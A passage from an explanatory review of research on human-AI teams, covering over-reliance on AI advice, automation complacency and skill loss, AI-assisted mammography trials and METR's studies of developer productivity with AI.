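| Those that Sonnet gets wrong alone | 36.7% | 20.6% |

With Sonnet's help, people gained about 7 points on the 65.3% of questions that Sonnet alone gets right and lost 16 on the rest, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini gets wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

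The loss matters most to anyone who wants the person to catch the machine's errors. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided people would get 78.0% right. If they were choosing between Sonnet and the people it had helped, they would get about 72% right, because those people's mistakes had become more like Sonnet's. On detailed plans that were unsafe, unaided people gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for people with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

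The study doesn't prove that the help caused these changes. Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that participants were randomly assigned to them. They also identified the machine's errors from the answers the models gave on their own, not from the advice people saw. On two of the eight question sets, the models could search the web when they worked alone but not when they helped people. On one of those sets, a test of factual knowledge, people with Sonnet's help scored 26 points lower than people without it.

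More direct evidence comes from cases where Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but another of its three was right. Of the people who picked one of the three, only 11% picked the right one in a set of questions about deception, and 16% in a set about which reply a person would prefer. They didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't just deferring to its ranking. When a model ranks a wrong answer first, that answer may come with a justification that persuades people too.

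The choice of questions also affects what the result implies about benchmark gains. Shi and colleagues left out tests on which a screening model scored 70% or more, because they wanted tasks where both people and machines make mistakes. When a machine is wrong a third of the time, people have many errors to miss. If it were wrong 2% of the time, the same fall in the share of errors they catch would lower average accuracy far less.

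### Advice that was wrong by design

The strongest evidence of over-reliance comes from questions chosen to mislead the machine. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details seldom appear in text on the internet, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. In four experiments, participants saw wrong answers that the model had given earlier. Participants could always decline to answer.

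When nothing was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people who could use it answered 9.2% correctly. Some of the people with the AI must therefore have given up answers they would have got right without it. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with it declined 6% of the time. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

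In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining to answer. In the first of these, payment raised the share of correct answers among people with the AI from 10% to 17%, and they asked for advice slightly less often. They still got about 81% of the questions wrong, which cost them an average of 6.4 cents per question. People without the AI lost an average of 1.3 cents, so both groups would have done better on average by declining every question.

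Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose everyday chatbot usually gets film questions right had a reason to expect the same here, and three more advanced models often answered most of these questions correctly. The experiment shows that people rarely detect a confidently stated mistake about something they don't know. It can't show how often they would miss such a mistake from a machine that is usually right, which Marcoccia and colleagues list among the things still to test.

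The same limit applies to a study they describe, in which Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly controlled how accurate the AI was. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

### Too little trust and too much at once

These findings seem to contradict the evidence that people give machines too little weight. They also conflict with older research on advice from other people, summarised by Marcoccia and colleagues. That research found that people typically move about a third of the way from their own opinion towards someone else's, although moving halfway would be more accurate.

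One difference between the experiments is how much people knew without the advice. Participants in the dot experiments could see the dots and were right 84% of the time alone, so they could compare the machine's answer with their own. Most participants in the film experiments had nothing to compare it with. Whether people commit to an answer first seems to matter less. In ChatBench, teams scored about the same whether people answered first or went straight to the model, and in the dot experiments people saw the machine's answer first and still gave it too little weight.

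The two errors can also occur together in one person. Suppose a person and a machine disagree on 40 cases, and the machine is right on 30 of them and the person on 10. The person follows the machine in 70% of the disagreements but can't tell which of its answers are right, so they accept 21 of its 30 right answers and 7 of its 10 wrong ones. They end up with 24 right answers, 21 from the machine and 3 of their own. A researcher who looks at all the disagreements will say that this person trusts the machine too little, since following it every time would give 30 right answers. A researcher who looks only at the machine's errors will say the opposite, since the person accepts 7 of the 10.

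Advising this person to trust the machine more would raise their score from 24 to 30, but they would then catch none of its errors. Advising them to be more sceptical would prevent a few errors but lose more correct answers. To do better than the machine, the person has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If they accepted 27 of its 30 right answers and only 3 of its 10 wrong ones, they would get 34 cases right.

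### What a randomised trial of feedback would settle

Telling people the right answer after each case could teach them to tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones, or it could teach them only that the machine is better than they are. A trial could distinguish the two by giving this feedback to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Within each half, the trial would also randomly assign who sees explanations and who works with the weaker or the stronger of two machines, both better than the participants. Everyone would then work through new cases without feedback, to show what they had learned.

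If feedback raises the team's score only to the machine's, people have learned to copy the machine. If the team scores higher than the machine, they have learned when to reject its answers. If feedback makes no difference, the positive figures in Berger and colleagues' analysis probably come from the kinds of task in which experimenters chose to give feedback. Comparing results for the two machines would also show whether feedback increases the carry-over rate or only raises both teams' scores by the same amount.

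Such a trial is feasible. Berger and colleagues found a difference of 0.34 between studies with and without feedback. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, a trial needs about 140 people in each group. Testing whether explanations make feedback more useful would take several times as many people.

The result would apply most directly to work in which people soon learn the right answer. Hiring is different, because a recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. People also need to see a machine fail before they can learn where it fails. A machine with 90% accuracy makes about three errors in the 30 cases of a typical experiment, and about ten in 100 cases. A machine with 99% accuracy makes about ten errors in 1,000 cases, so its users need ten times as long to learn the same lesson, even if someone tells them the right answer every time.

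## Does reliable automation make people worse at catching its failures?

Bainbridge made two claims that experimenters can test separately. The first is that people who supervise a reliable machine stop watching it closely and miss its failures. The second is that people who no longer do a task lose the skill to do it. A pilot who is out of practice may notice a failure at once but handle it badly, and a skilled pilot may miss a failure because they are looking elsewhere. In the earlier formula for harmful failures, attention mostly affects *c*, the share of failures that people notice, and skill mostly affects *r*, the share of noticed failures that they handle successfully.

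### Watching a machine while doing other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation can make people complacent. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with faults in a simulated engine. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

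The second result narrows Bainbridge's claim. Unlike the people in the vigilance research she cited, these participants monitored well when they had no other work. When they did, they apparently neglected the automated task, which seemed not to need their attention. This neglect is hard to avoid in practice, because organisations often automate a task so that people can do something else.

The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, not a better machine with a worse one. It shows that *c* depends on the machine's track record as well as on the person, but a buyer can't use it to predict how far *c* will fall when M rises.

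### An aid that is worse than none

When automation is unreliable, making it more reliable clearly helps. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarises research on diagnostic aids that are sometimes wrong. When the aid is more reliable than the person, the two together usually do better than the person alone but no better than the aid alone. As the aid's reliability falls, people rely on it less, but not by enough. Below about 75% reliability (a d′ of 1.35), they may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore. This threshold comes partly from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon.

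The accuracy an aid needs to be helpful can't be the same for every task, because it must depend on how well people do without help. A machine that spotted fake hotel reviews was right 73% of the time, and it helped people who were right 55% of the time on their own. Someone who is right 95% of the time could do worse by relying on an aid that is right 85% of the time.

The finding also counts against Wiener and Curry's suggestion that operators of very unreliable equipment would expect failures and cope with them. People evidently keep using some aids that are bad enough to hurt their performance. Raising an aid's reliability from 65% to 85% could therefore turn it from harmful to useful. If better machines ever make teams worse, it should happen at higher reliability, where failures are rare enough that people stop looking for them.

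### Routine work and sudden breakdowns

The main statistical support for Bainbridge comes from a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 experiments that varied the *degree of automation*, meaning how much of a task the machine does. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes and defends this meta-analysis. In a hospital, for example, a machine might only draw attention to abnormal symptoms, or it might also combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through an automatic pump. The researchers expected that more automation would help while it worked and do more damage when it failed. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

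Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the versions of the machine within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by how well people did, treating performance differences that weren't significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's τ, a correlation between the two rankings. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with better performance, −1 if every increase goes with worse performance, and 0 if there is no pattern.

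| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of automation in routine work is well established (p < 0.001). The harm after a breakdown is less certain, because its p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, which detects an effect only in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.06. The results for workload and awareness are even weaker.

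The pattern was much stronger in six experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action: τ was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same research group ran both. The −0.90 justifies more experiments of this kind, but it is too little evidence for a design rule.

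These figures can't go into the break-even condition because τ measures only the direction of a change, not its size. A τ of −1 could mean that people took two seconds longer to respond or that they crashed the plane. The breakdowns were also complete, so people had to do the whole task themselves. When an AI system gives one confident wrong answer in a hundred, its user instead has to notice that something has gone wrong.

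The degree of automation is also separate from the machine's accuracy. A hospital can replace a diagnostic program with a more accurate one without changing the doctor's role, and the meta-analysis doesn't cover that upgrade. It becomes relevant if the hospital takes the higher score as a reason to let the program choose the treatment too.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most participants in those experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning wrote in one article that twenty years of realistic simulator studies had made them doubt the value of such models to designers. They then tested the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), where licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with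 the degree of automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

In this study, a computerised system guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief equipment. Crews worked without it and with three degrees of support, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed and the guidance system didn't. A working aid should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the lumberjack effect doesn't apply here. In a proper test, the guidance system would recommend a wrong step or leave out a critical fact.

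This objection is right about the theory, but the result is still useful to a plant owner. Crews have to deal with faults in the plant as well as in their software, and Bainbridge feared that automation would make them worse at this. In this simulator, more automation did not noticeably weaken their response to a fault in the plant.

With only eight crews, the study could have missed smaller effects. Even though each crew worked at every level of automation, a simple comparison of two levels would reliably detect only a very large effect, at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences between those levels. Every scenario also involved a stuck valve, so crews had good reason to expect one after the first.

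The finding on awareness is open to a different objection. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators how important various readings were, which Wickens and colleagues say is partly a test of general knowledge. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Operators did rate themselves as more out of touch with the process as automation increased, as predicted, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight. The ratings don't settle the matter either, because Endsley's work on self-ratings showed that people are poor judges of their own awareness.

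Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Other studies of complex work have had mixed results. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for nuclear operators and found that high automation gave good performance and a lower workload but reduced situation awareness. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, found that automation reduced workload in a complex control task during both normal and disrupted periods, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation.

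Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the effect applies to real workplaces. The accidents that Strauch described show that skilled crews can lose track of an automated process. Nobody has measured how much more often this happens as the machine takes over more of the work.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

To test directly whether a more accurate machine can lower the team's score, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* varied the machine's accuracy and kept the person's role the same. Each of 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were correct.

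Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three versions. One was right about 75% of the time, another about 85%, and the third always. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, using the AI for the last eight, and then judged 32 without feedback. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

| | No AI | Weaker AI | Better AI | Perfect AI |
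|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The better AI was ten points more accurate than the weaker one, but its users were one point less accurate than the weaker AI's users, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). A rough calculation from the p-value puts the true change in users' accuracy between a loss of four points and a gain of two. That is a carry-over rate between −0.4 and 0.2 points per point of AI improvement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that most of the AI's gain didn't carry over to its users' accuracy, though it doesn't establish that the better AI made their decisions worse.

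Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiters' confidence. Recruiters using the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls. This result is the main support for the paper's claim that a better AI can be a worse partner.

Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent 50% longer. This doesn't fit the title's suggestion that the better AI made people careless. The other measure of effort, how often recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly between the two groups with AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI may have worked harder than usual because they were told it was wrong a quarter of the time.

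### Two kinds of mistake in the recruiters' decisions

This is the only one of the experiments on attention that lets us estimate both the machine's error rate and the share of its errors that people caught. Each decision had two options, so a recruiter who overruled a wrong recommendation was always right. If the AI's stated accuracy held for the 32 scored applications, we can use the accuracy figures and the share of decisions that followed the AI to work out how often recruiters overruled wrong recommendations and how often they overruled correct ones.

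| Per 100 applications | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong | 25 | 15 |
| Recruiters accept a wrong recommendation | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| Recruiters overrule a correct recommendation | 23.2 | 18.3 |
| Recruiters are wrong in total | 24.6 | 25.6 |

Recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker AI's errors and 52% of the better AI's. The better AI made 1.7 times fewer errors, but recruiters missed a share about nine times as large, so five times as many errors got through. The better AI therefore fails the break-even condition by a wide margin. Bainbridge's argument predicts this pattern.

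Yet total accuracy barely changed. The break-even condition assumes that people leave the AI's correct recommendations alone, but with either AI, most of the recruiters' mistakes came from overruling them. They did this less often with the better AI, which almost offset the increase in wrong recommendations they accepted. In a task where accepting a wrong recommendation does far more harm than overruling a correct one, the same results would make the better AI the more dangerous choice.

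The 95% catch rate is suspiciously high for people who got only 72% of applications right on their own. They also agreed with the weaker AI only 53% of the time (see table), but they would have agreed with it about 61% of the time by coincidence if they had ignored it and their own judgments had been unrelated to its errors. The AI's errors may have fallen on applications that people found easy, or its accuracy on the scored applications may have differed from the stated figure. If its accuracy was really 70%, the catch rate would be about 87%, still far above 52%.

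In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the experiment. Recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% by accepting all its recommendations, so their vigilance lowered their accuracy. Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. One group read that its AI performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its AI performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have changed behaviour more than the numbers did. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, though it might reproduce the difference in time.

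Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which decisions first get worse and then better as the AI improves, as in the example of the clerk who could phone about any invoice. The results roughly fit this pattern. Replacing the weaker AI with the better one gained nothing, but moving from there to a perfect AI gained ten points, a carry-over rate of about 0.7. Effort can't explain all of it, though, because recruiters who worked without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

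### Whether pilots and doctors lose the skill

A lost skill takes longer to recover than lapsed attention, which can return as soon as something goes wrong. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying without automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

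The pilots' trouble with the mental tasks fits Bainbridge's claim about knowledge that people seldom use, but they largely kept the feel for the controls that she expected operators to lose. Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots years earlier, so the pilots' mental skills may never have been strong. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on the mental tasks, which suggests that what people do while they supervise affects what they retain.

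A 2025 study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. It covered four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during the examination, and it included only examinations that doctors carried out without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

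Doctors may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have searched less hard because they were used to the AI prompting them. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, since the two groups were different people and may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Even if the doctors did get worse, the figures describe only their work without AI. With AI, they could still have found more adenomas than they used to find alone. The study is therefore a reason to worry about what happens when the AI is unavailable, but it isn't evidence that doctors and AI perform worse together.

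### Ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 participants in total. The experiments randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, so the two groups should have been similar at the start. One group could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, then lost access without warning and had to solve three more alone. The other group worked without AI throughout.

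| Experiment | Correct after AI help | Correct without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. This rule and a simple attention check removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants probably remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and exclusion rates were about equal. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained significant, while the difference in skipping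 was no longer significant.

Reduced effort and lack of practice are more natural explanations for the gap than forgetting, since adults are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. People without the AI had more practice because they had just worked through 11 similar problems and seen the right answer after each mistake. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to persist once the AI was removed. Skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers, which could reflect either carelessness or lack of practice.

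How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, close to the 77% solved by people who never had the AI. But participants chose how to use it, so these gaps may partly reflect differences between the people. Those who had access but said they didn't use it solved 89%, well above the group that never had it, even though neither group got any help. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, although their scores on the three easy opening problems were not significantly different.

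These experiments show that a short period of help can leave people less ready to work alone straight afterwards. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over years. They also didn't test whether people catch the AI's mistakes, because the AI had the correct solution to every problem. The effect might never matter to a team whose AI is always available, but it would leave a team less ready to take over during an outage.

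### Measurements over months and years

To find out whether people lose skill, an employer would have to test the same people before they start using a machine and at intervals afterwards. It could randomly assign half of them to practice regularly without the machine. If skill declines only in the group without practice, changes in the work or the workforce can't be the cause.

The tests should also separate skill from effort. Some could be announced in advance with a bonus for accuracy, and others given without warning during ordinary work. If people do well only when they expect a test, they still have the skill but aren't using it. If they do badly on both kinds but recover after an hour of practice, they are rusty, whereas people who need weeks of retraining have lost more of the skill.

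Catch rates are harder to measure because reliable machines seldom fail. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% takes roughly 290 machine errors at each stage. A machine that is wrong in 1% of cases would make that many in about 29,000 cases, and somebody would have to establish the right answer in all of them. The alternative is to plant known errors, but planting many would keep people alert and hide the complacency the test is meant to find. Planting one error a month for each of fifty people would give 300 in half a year. In dangerous work, the test has to run in a simulator.

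The planted errors should stay equally hard to spot when the machine changes, so that a lower catch rate means people are checking less well, not that the errors are subtler. A separate count of the new machine's real errors would then show whether they have fallen enough to offset the lower catch rate. Airlines already bring pilots back to simulators for regular checks and could collect much of this data there. But in many offices, once everyone uses the AI, nobody has an occasion to do the job without it.

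## Do the findings hold in hospitals, offices and software projects?

Most experiments that score people, AI and human-AI teams last under an hour, with little at stake, whereas professionals work with AI for years, on cases that matter, and often alongside colleagues. Breast screening is a good setting for studying this kind of work because clinics have used software to help read mammograms since the late 1990s, and they usually learn within a few years which women had cancer.

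### Marks on a mammogram

The early programs, called *computer-aided detection* (CAD), marked places on a mammogram that might be cancer. A radiologist looked at the marks and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. US regulators approved CAD for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare covered it by 2002. By 2008 clinics used it for 74% of mammograms, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

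Computer-aided detection (CAD) looked useful in tests on old mammograms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that earlier radiologists had passed as clear. In 31 cases, the woman developed cancer before her next screening.

| | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CAD alone | 51.6% | 82.0% |
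| Radiologists alone | 32.2% | 16.9% |
| Radiologists with CAD | 42.1% | 23.9% |

CAD found more of the cancers than the radiologists did and raised their detection rate by ten points. But it made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 82% of the healthy women, and radiologists who used it recalled more healthy women. The figures in the table give a d′, the signal detection measure that accounts for both hits and false alarms, of 0.50 for radiologists alone and 0.51 with CAD, so CAD hardly helped them tell cancer from healthy tissue. It mainly made them more willing to recall women, and they could have got nearly the same result without it by lowering their own threshold for recall.

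About a quarter of the women in this test had cancer. In a clinic where 80 of every 10,000 women have cancer, the same changes in detection and recall rates would mean about 8 more cancers found and about 700 more healthy women recalled. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (2014), a later test with 20 readers, found that CAD raised the share of cancers detected by about three percentage points, but 30 of its 100 sets of images showed cancer, which is also a much higher proportion than in such a clinic.

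Researchers who studied ordinary clinics didn't find even these gains. According to the review, Fenton and colleagues (2007) found that radiologists at American community clinics between 1998 and 2002 were less accurate overall with CAD. A study published in July 2011 found that CAD led radiologists to recall more healthy women without detecting a larger share of cancers. Fenton and colleagues did not assign CAD at random, so clinics that bought it may have differed from the others. Even so, a buyer who knew only what share of cancers CAD marked could not have foreseen these results.

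### A Swedish trial of newer AI

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with a newer AI system or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The table gives the main results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The rates in the last row are as reported by HealthDay (2026).

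| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Unlike the older programs, this AI helped radiologists find more cancers without more false alarms. The gain was larger among women with extremely dense breasts, for whom screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

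The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs careful interpretation because the trial counted only cancers that were eventually found. The published rates imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 77. Between screenings, about 82 women were diagnosed in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference of only 11. If all 77 extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced before the next screening, the number diagnosed between screenings would have fallen from 93 to about 16. Most of them would therefore probably not have come to light before the next screening, if at all. Early detection can save a woman's life if the cancer is dangerous, but it leads to needless treatment if the cancer would never have caused trouble.

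Cancers diagnosed between screenings were less often invasive or large in the AI group, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. That group also had 12% fewer of these cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of that size.

### A better machine or a better division of work

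The newer AI also had a larger role than CAD. It helped radiologists detect cancers and sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Since the standard method requires two readings per mammogram, this implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms were read only once.

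Sorting explains the reduced workload, but it can't easily explain the extra cancers found. If radiologists read each mammogram as they would have otherwise, removing the second reader from most of them can only reduce the number detected, unless second readers often talk first readers out of correct recalls. The extra detections must come from the AI's help with individual mammograms or from a change in how radiologists read. For example, they may have looked harder at mammograms the AI rated as risky, or been less tired because they had fewer to read.

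The trial can't separate these explanations because every woman in the AI group got both the sorting and the help in detection. Researchers could separate them with four groups: one with the sorting, one with the help in detection, one with both and one with neither. Marks from the older programs did little for radiologists, and Agarwal and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI predictions alone may not help experts. But the trial can't show whether the newer system's accuracy explains the result, because it had no group with an older program. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so the AI's own performance can't be compared with the team's.

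The trial also tested clinics with the AI switched on, so it doesn't show whether doctors do worse when the AI is off, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested they might.

### Developers who no longer want to work without AI

METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, they overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

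*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, but the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

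These figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose all tasks are the same length, and AI halves the time for one in three and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is then 17%, but if developers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

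Timing was also unreliable for people who ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy. METR's February 2026 update concludes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that the new data are very weak evidence of how much faster.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the outside analyst TFD looked for signs of the missing tasks in the remaining data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers had some idea where AI would help, and the tasks they withheld may well have been the ones where it helped most.

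### Faster at what?

METR has since tried less expensive methods, which have produced much larger estimates of AI's benefit. In its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how much the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

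Another METR study (2026) used records of 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of work without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time the staff spent. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the time savings, partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A check on one person's work found that between three and four of eight finished changes were such jobs.

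A METR note on task substitution (2026) explains why these numbers can differ so much even if every measurement is right. Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time each piece of code takes, and the engineer uses the time saved to write eight pieces instead of four.

- The *old* day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%.
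- The *new* day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in *value* lies between the two. It is 41% if value depends equally on documents and code and the engineer needs both.

If code is five times faster to write and each piece used to take five hours, the three figures become 67%, 200% and 124%. Session records cover only the new mix of tasks, so figures based on them are high. METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks".

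The same difficulty affects estimates for whole companies. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

METR later examined Anthropic from the inside. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't check the inference.

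### Laboratory gains and workplace gains

A review of coding assistants found the same contrast between artificial and ordinary settings as the mammogram studies did. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies that compared programmers' productivity with and without AI. The average gain was *g* = 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

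| Setting | Studies | Average gain (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments | 7 | 0.73 |
| Companies | 3 | 0.19 (could be zero) |
| Open-source projects | 4 | 0.01 (could be zero) |

Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained. At work, programmers have to fit new code into a large existing program, meet quality standards and wait for colleagues to review it. An assistant that writes a function in seconds saves none of that time. But some of the contrast may come from how researchers measured productivity. Nine of the studies timed tasks, while four counted *commits*, the batches of changes that programmers save to a project. A programmer who finishes the same work sooner, without taking on more, would count as more productive only in the studies that timed tasks.

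The studies with the least risk of bias also found smaller gains, averaging 0.08 compared with 0.50 for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. The review includes only three company studies, too few to distinguish a modest benefit at work from none.

Maier and colleagues also added the studies to their average one at a time, in order of publication. The average stayed level from 2022 to 2025 while models improved greatly, so they suggest that the models' abilities may not be the main source of the gains. If so, benchmark progress would help programmers little. But a running average is a poor way to detect a trend because old results stay in it. If twelve early studies averaged 0.30 and four later ones averaged 0.45, the running average would rise only from 0.30 to about 0.34. A shift over time towards studies in real workplaces, where gains are smaller, could also hide the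 effect of better models.

The review also covers ten studies of programming students. Those who had learned with AI did much better than other students in exams where they could still use it (*g* = 0.76), but only about as well in exams where they couldn't (*g* = −0.06).

### Colleagues and bottlenecks

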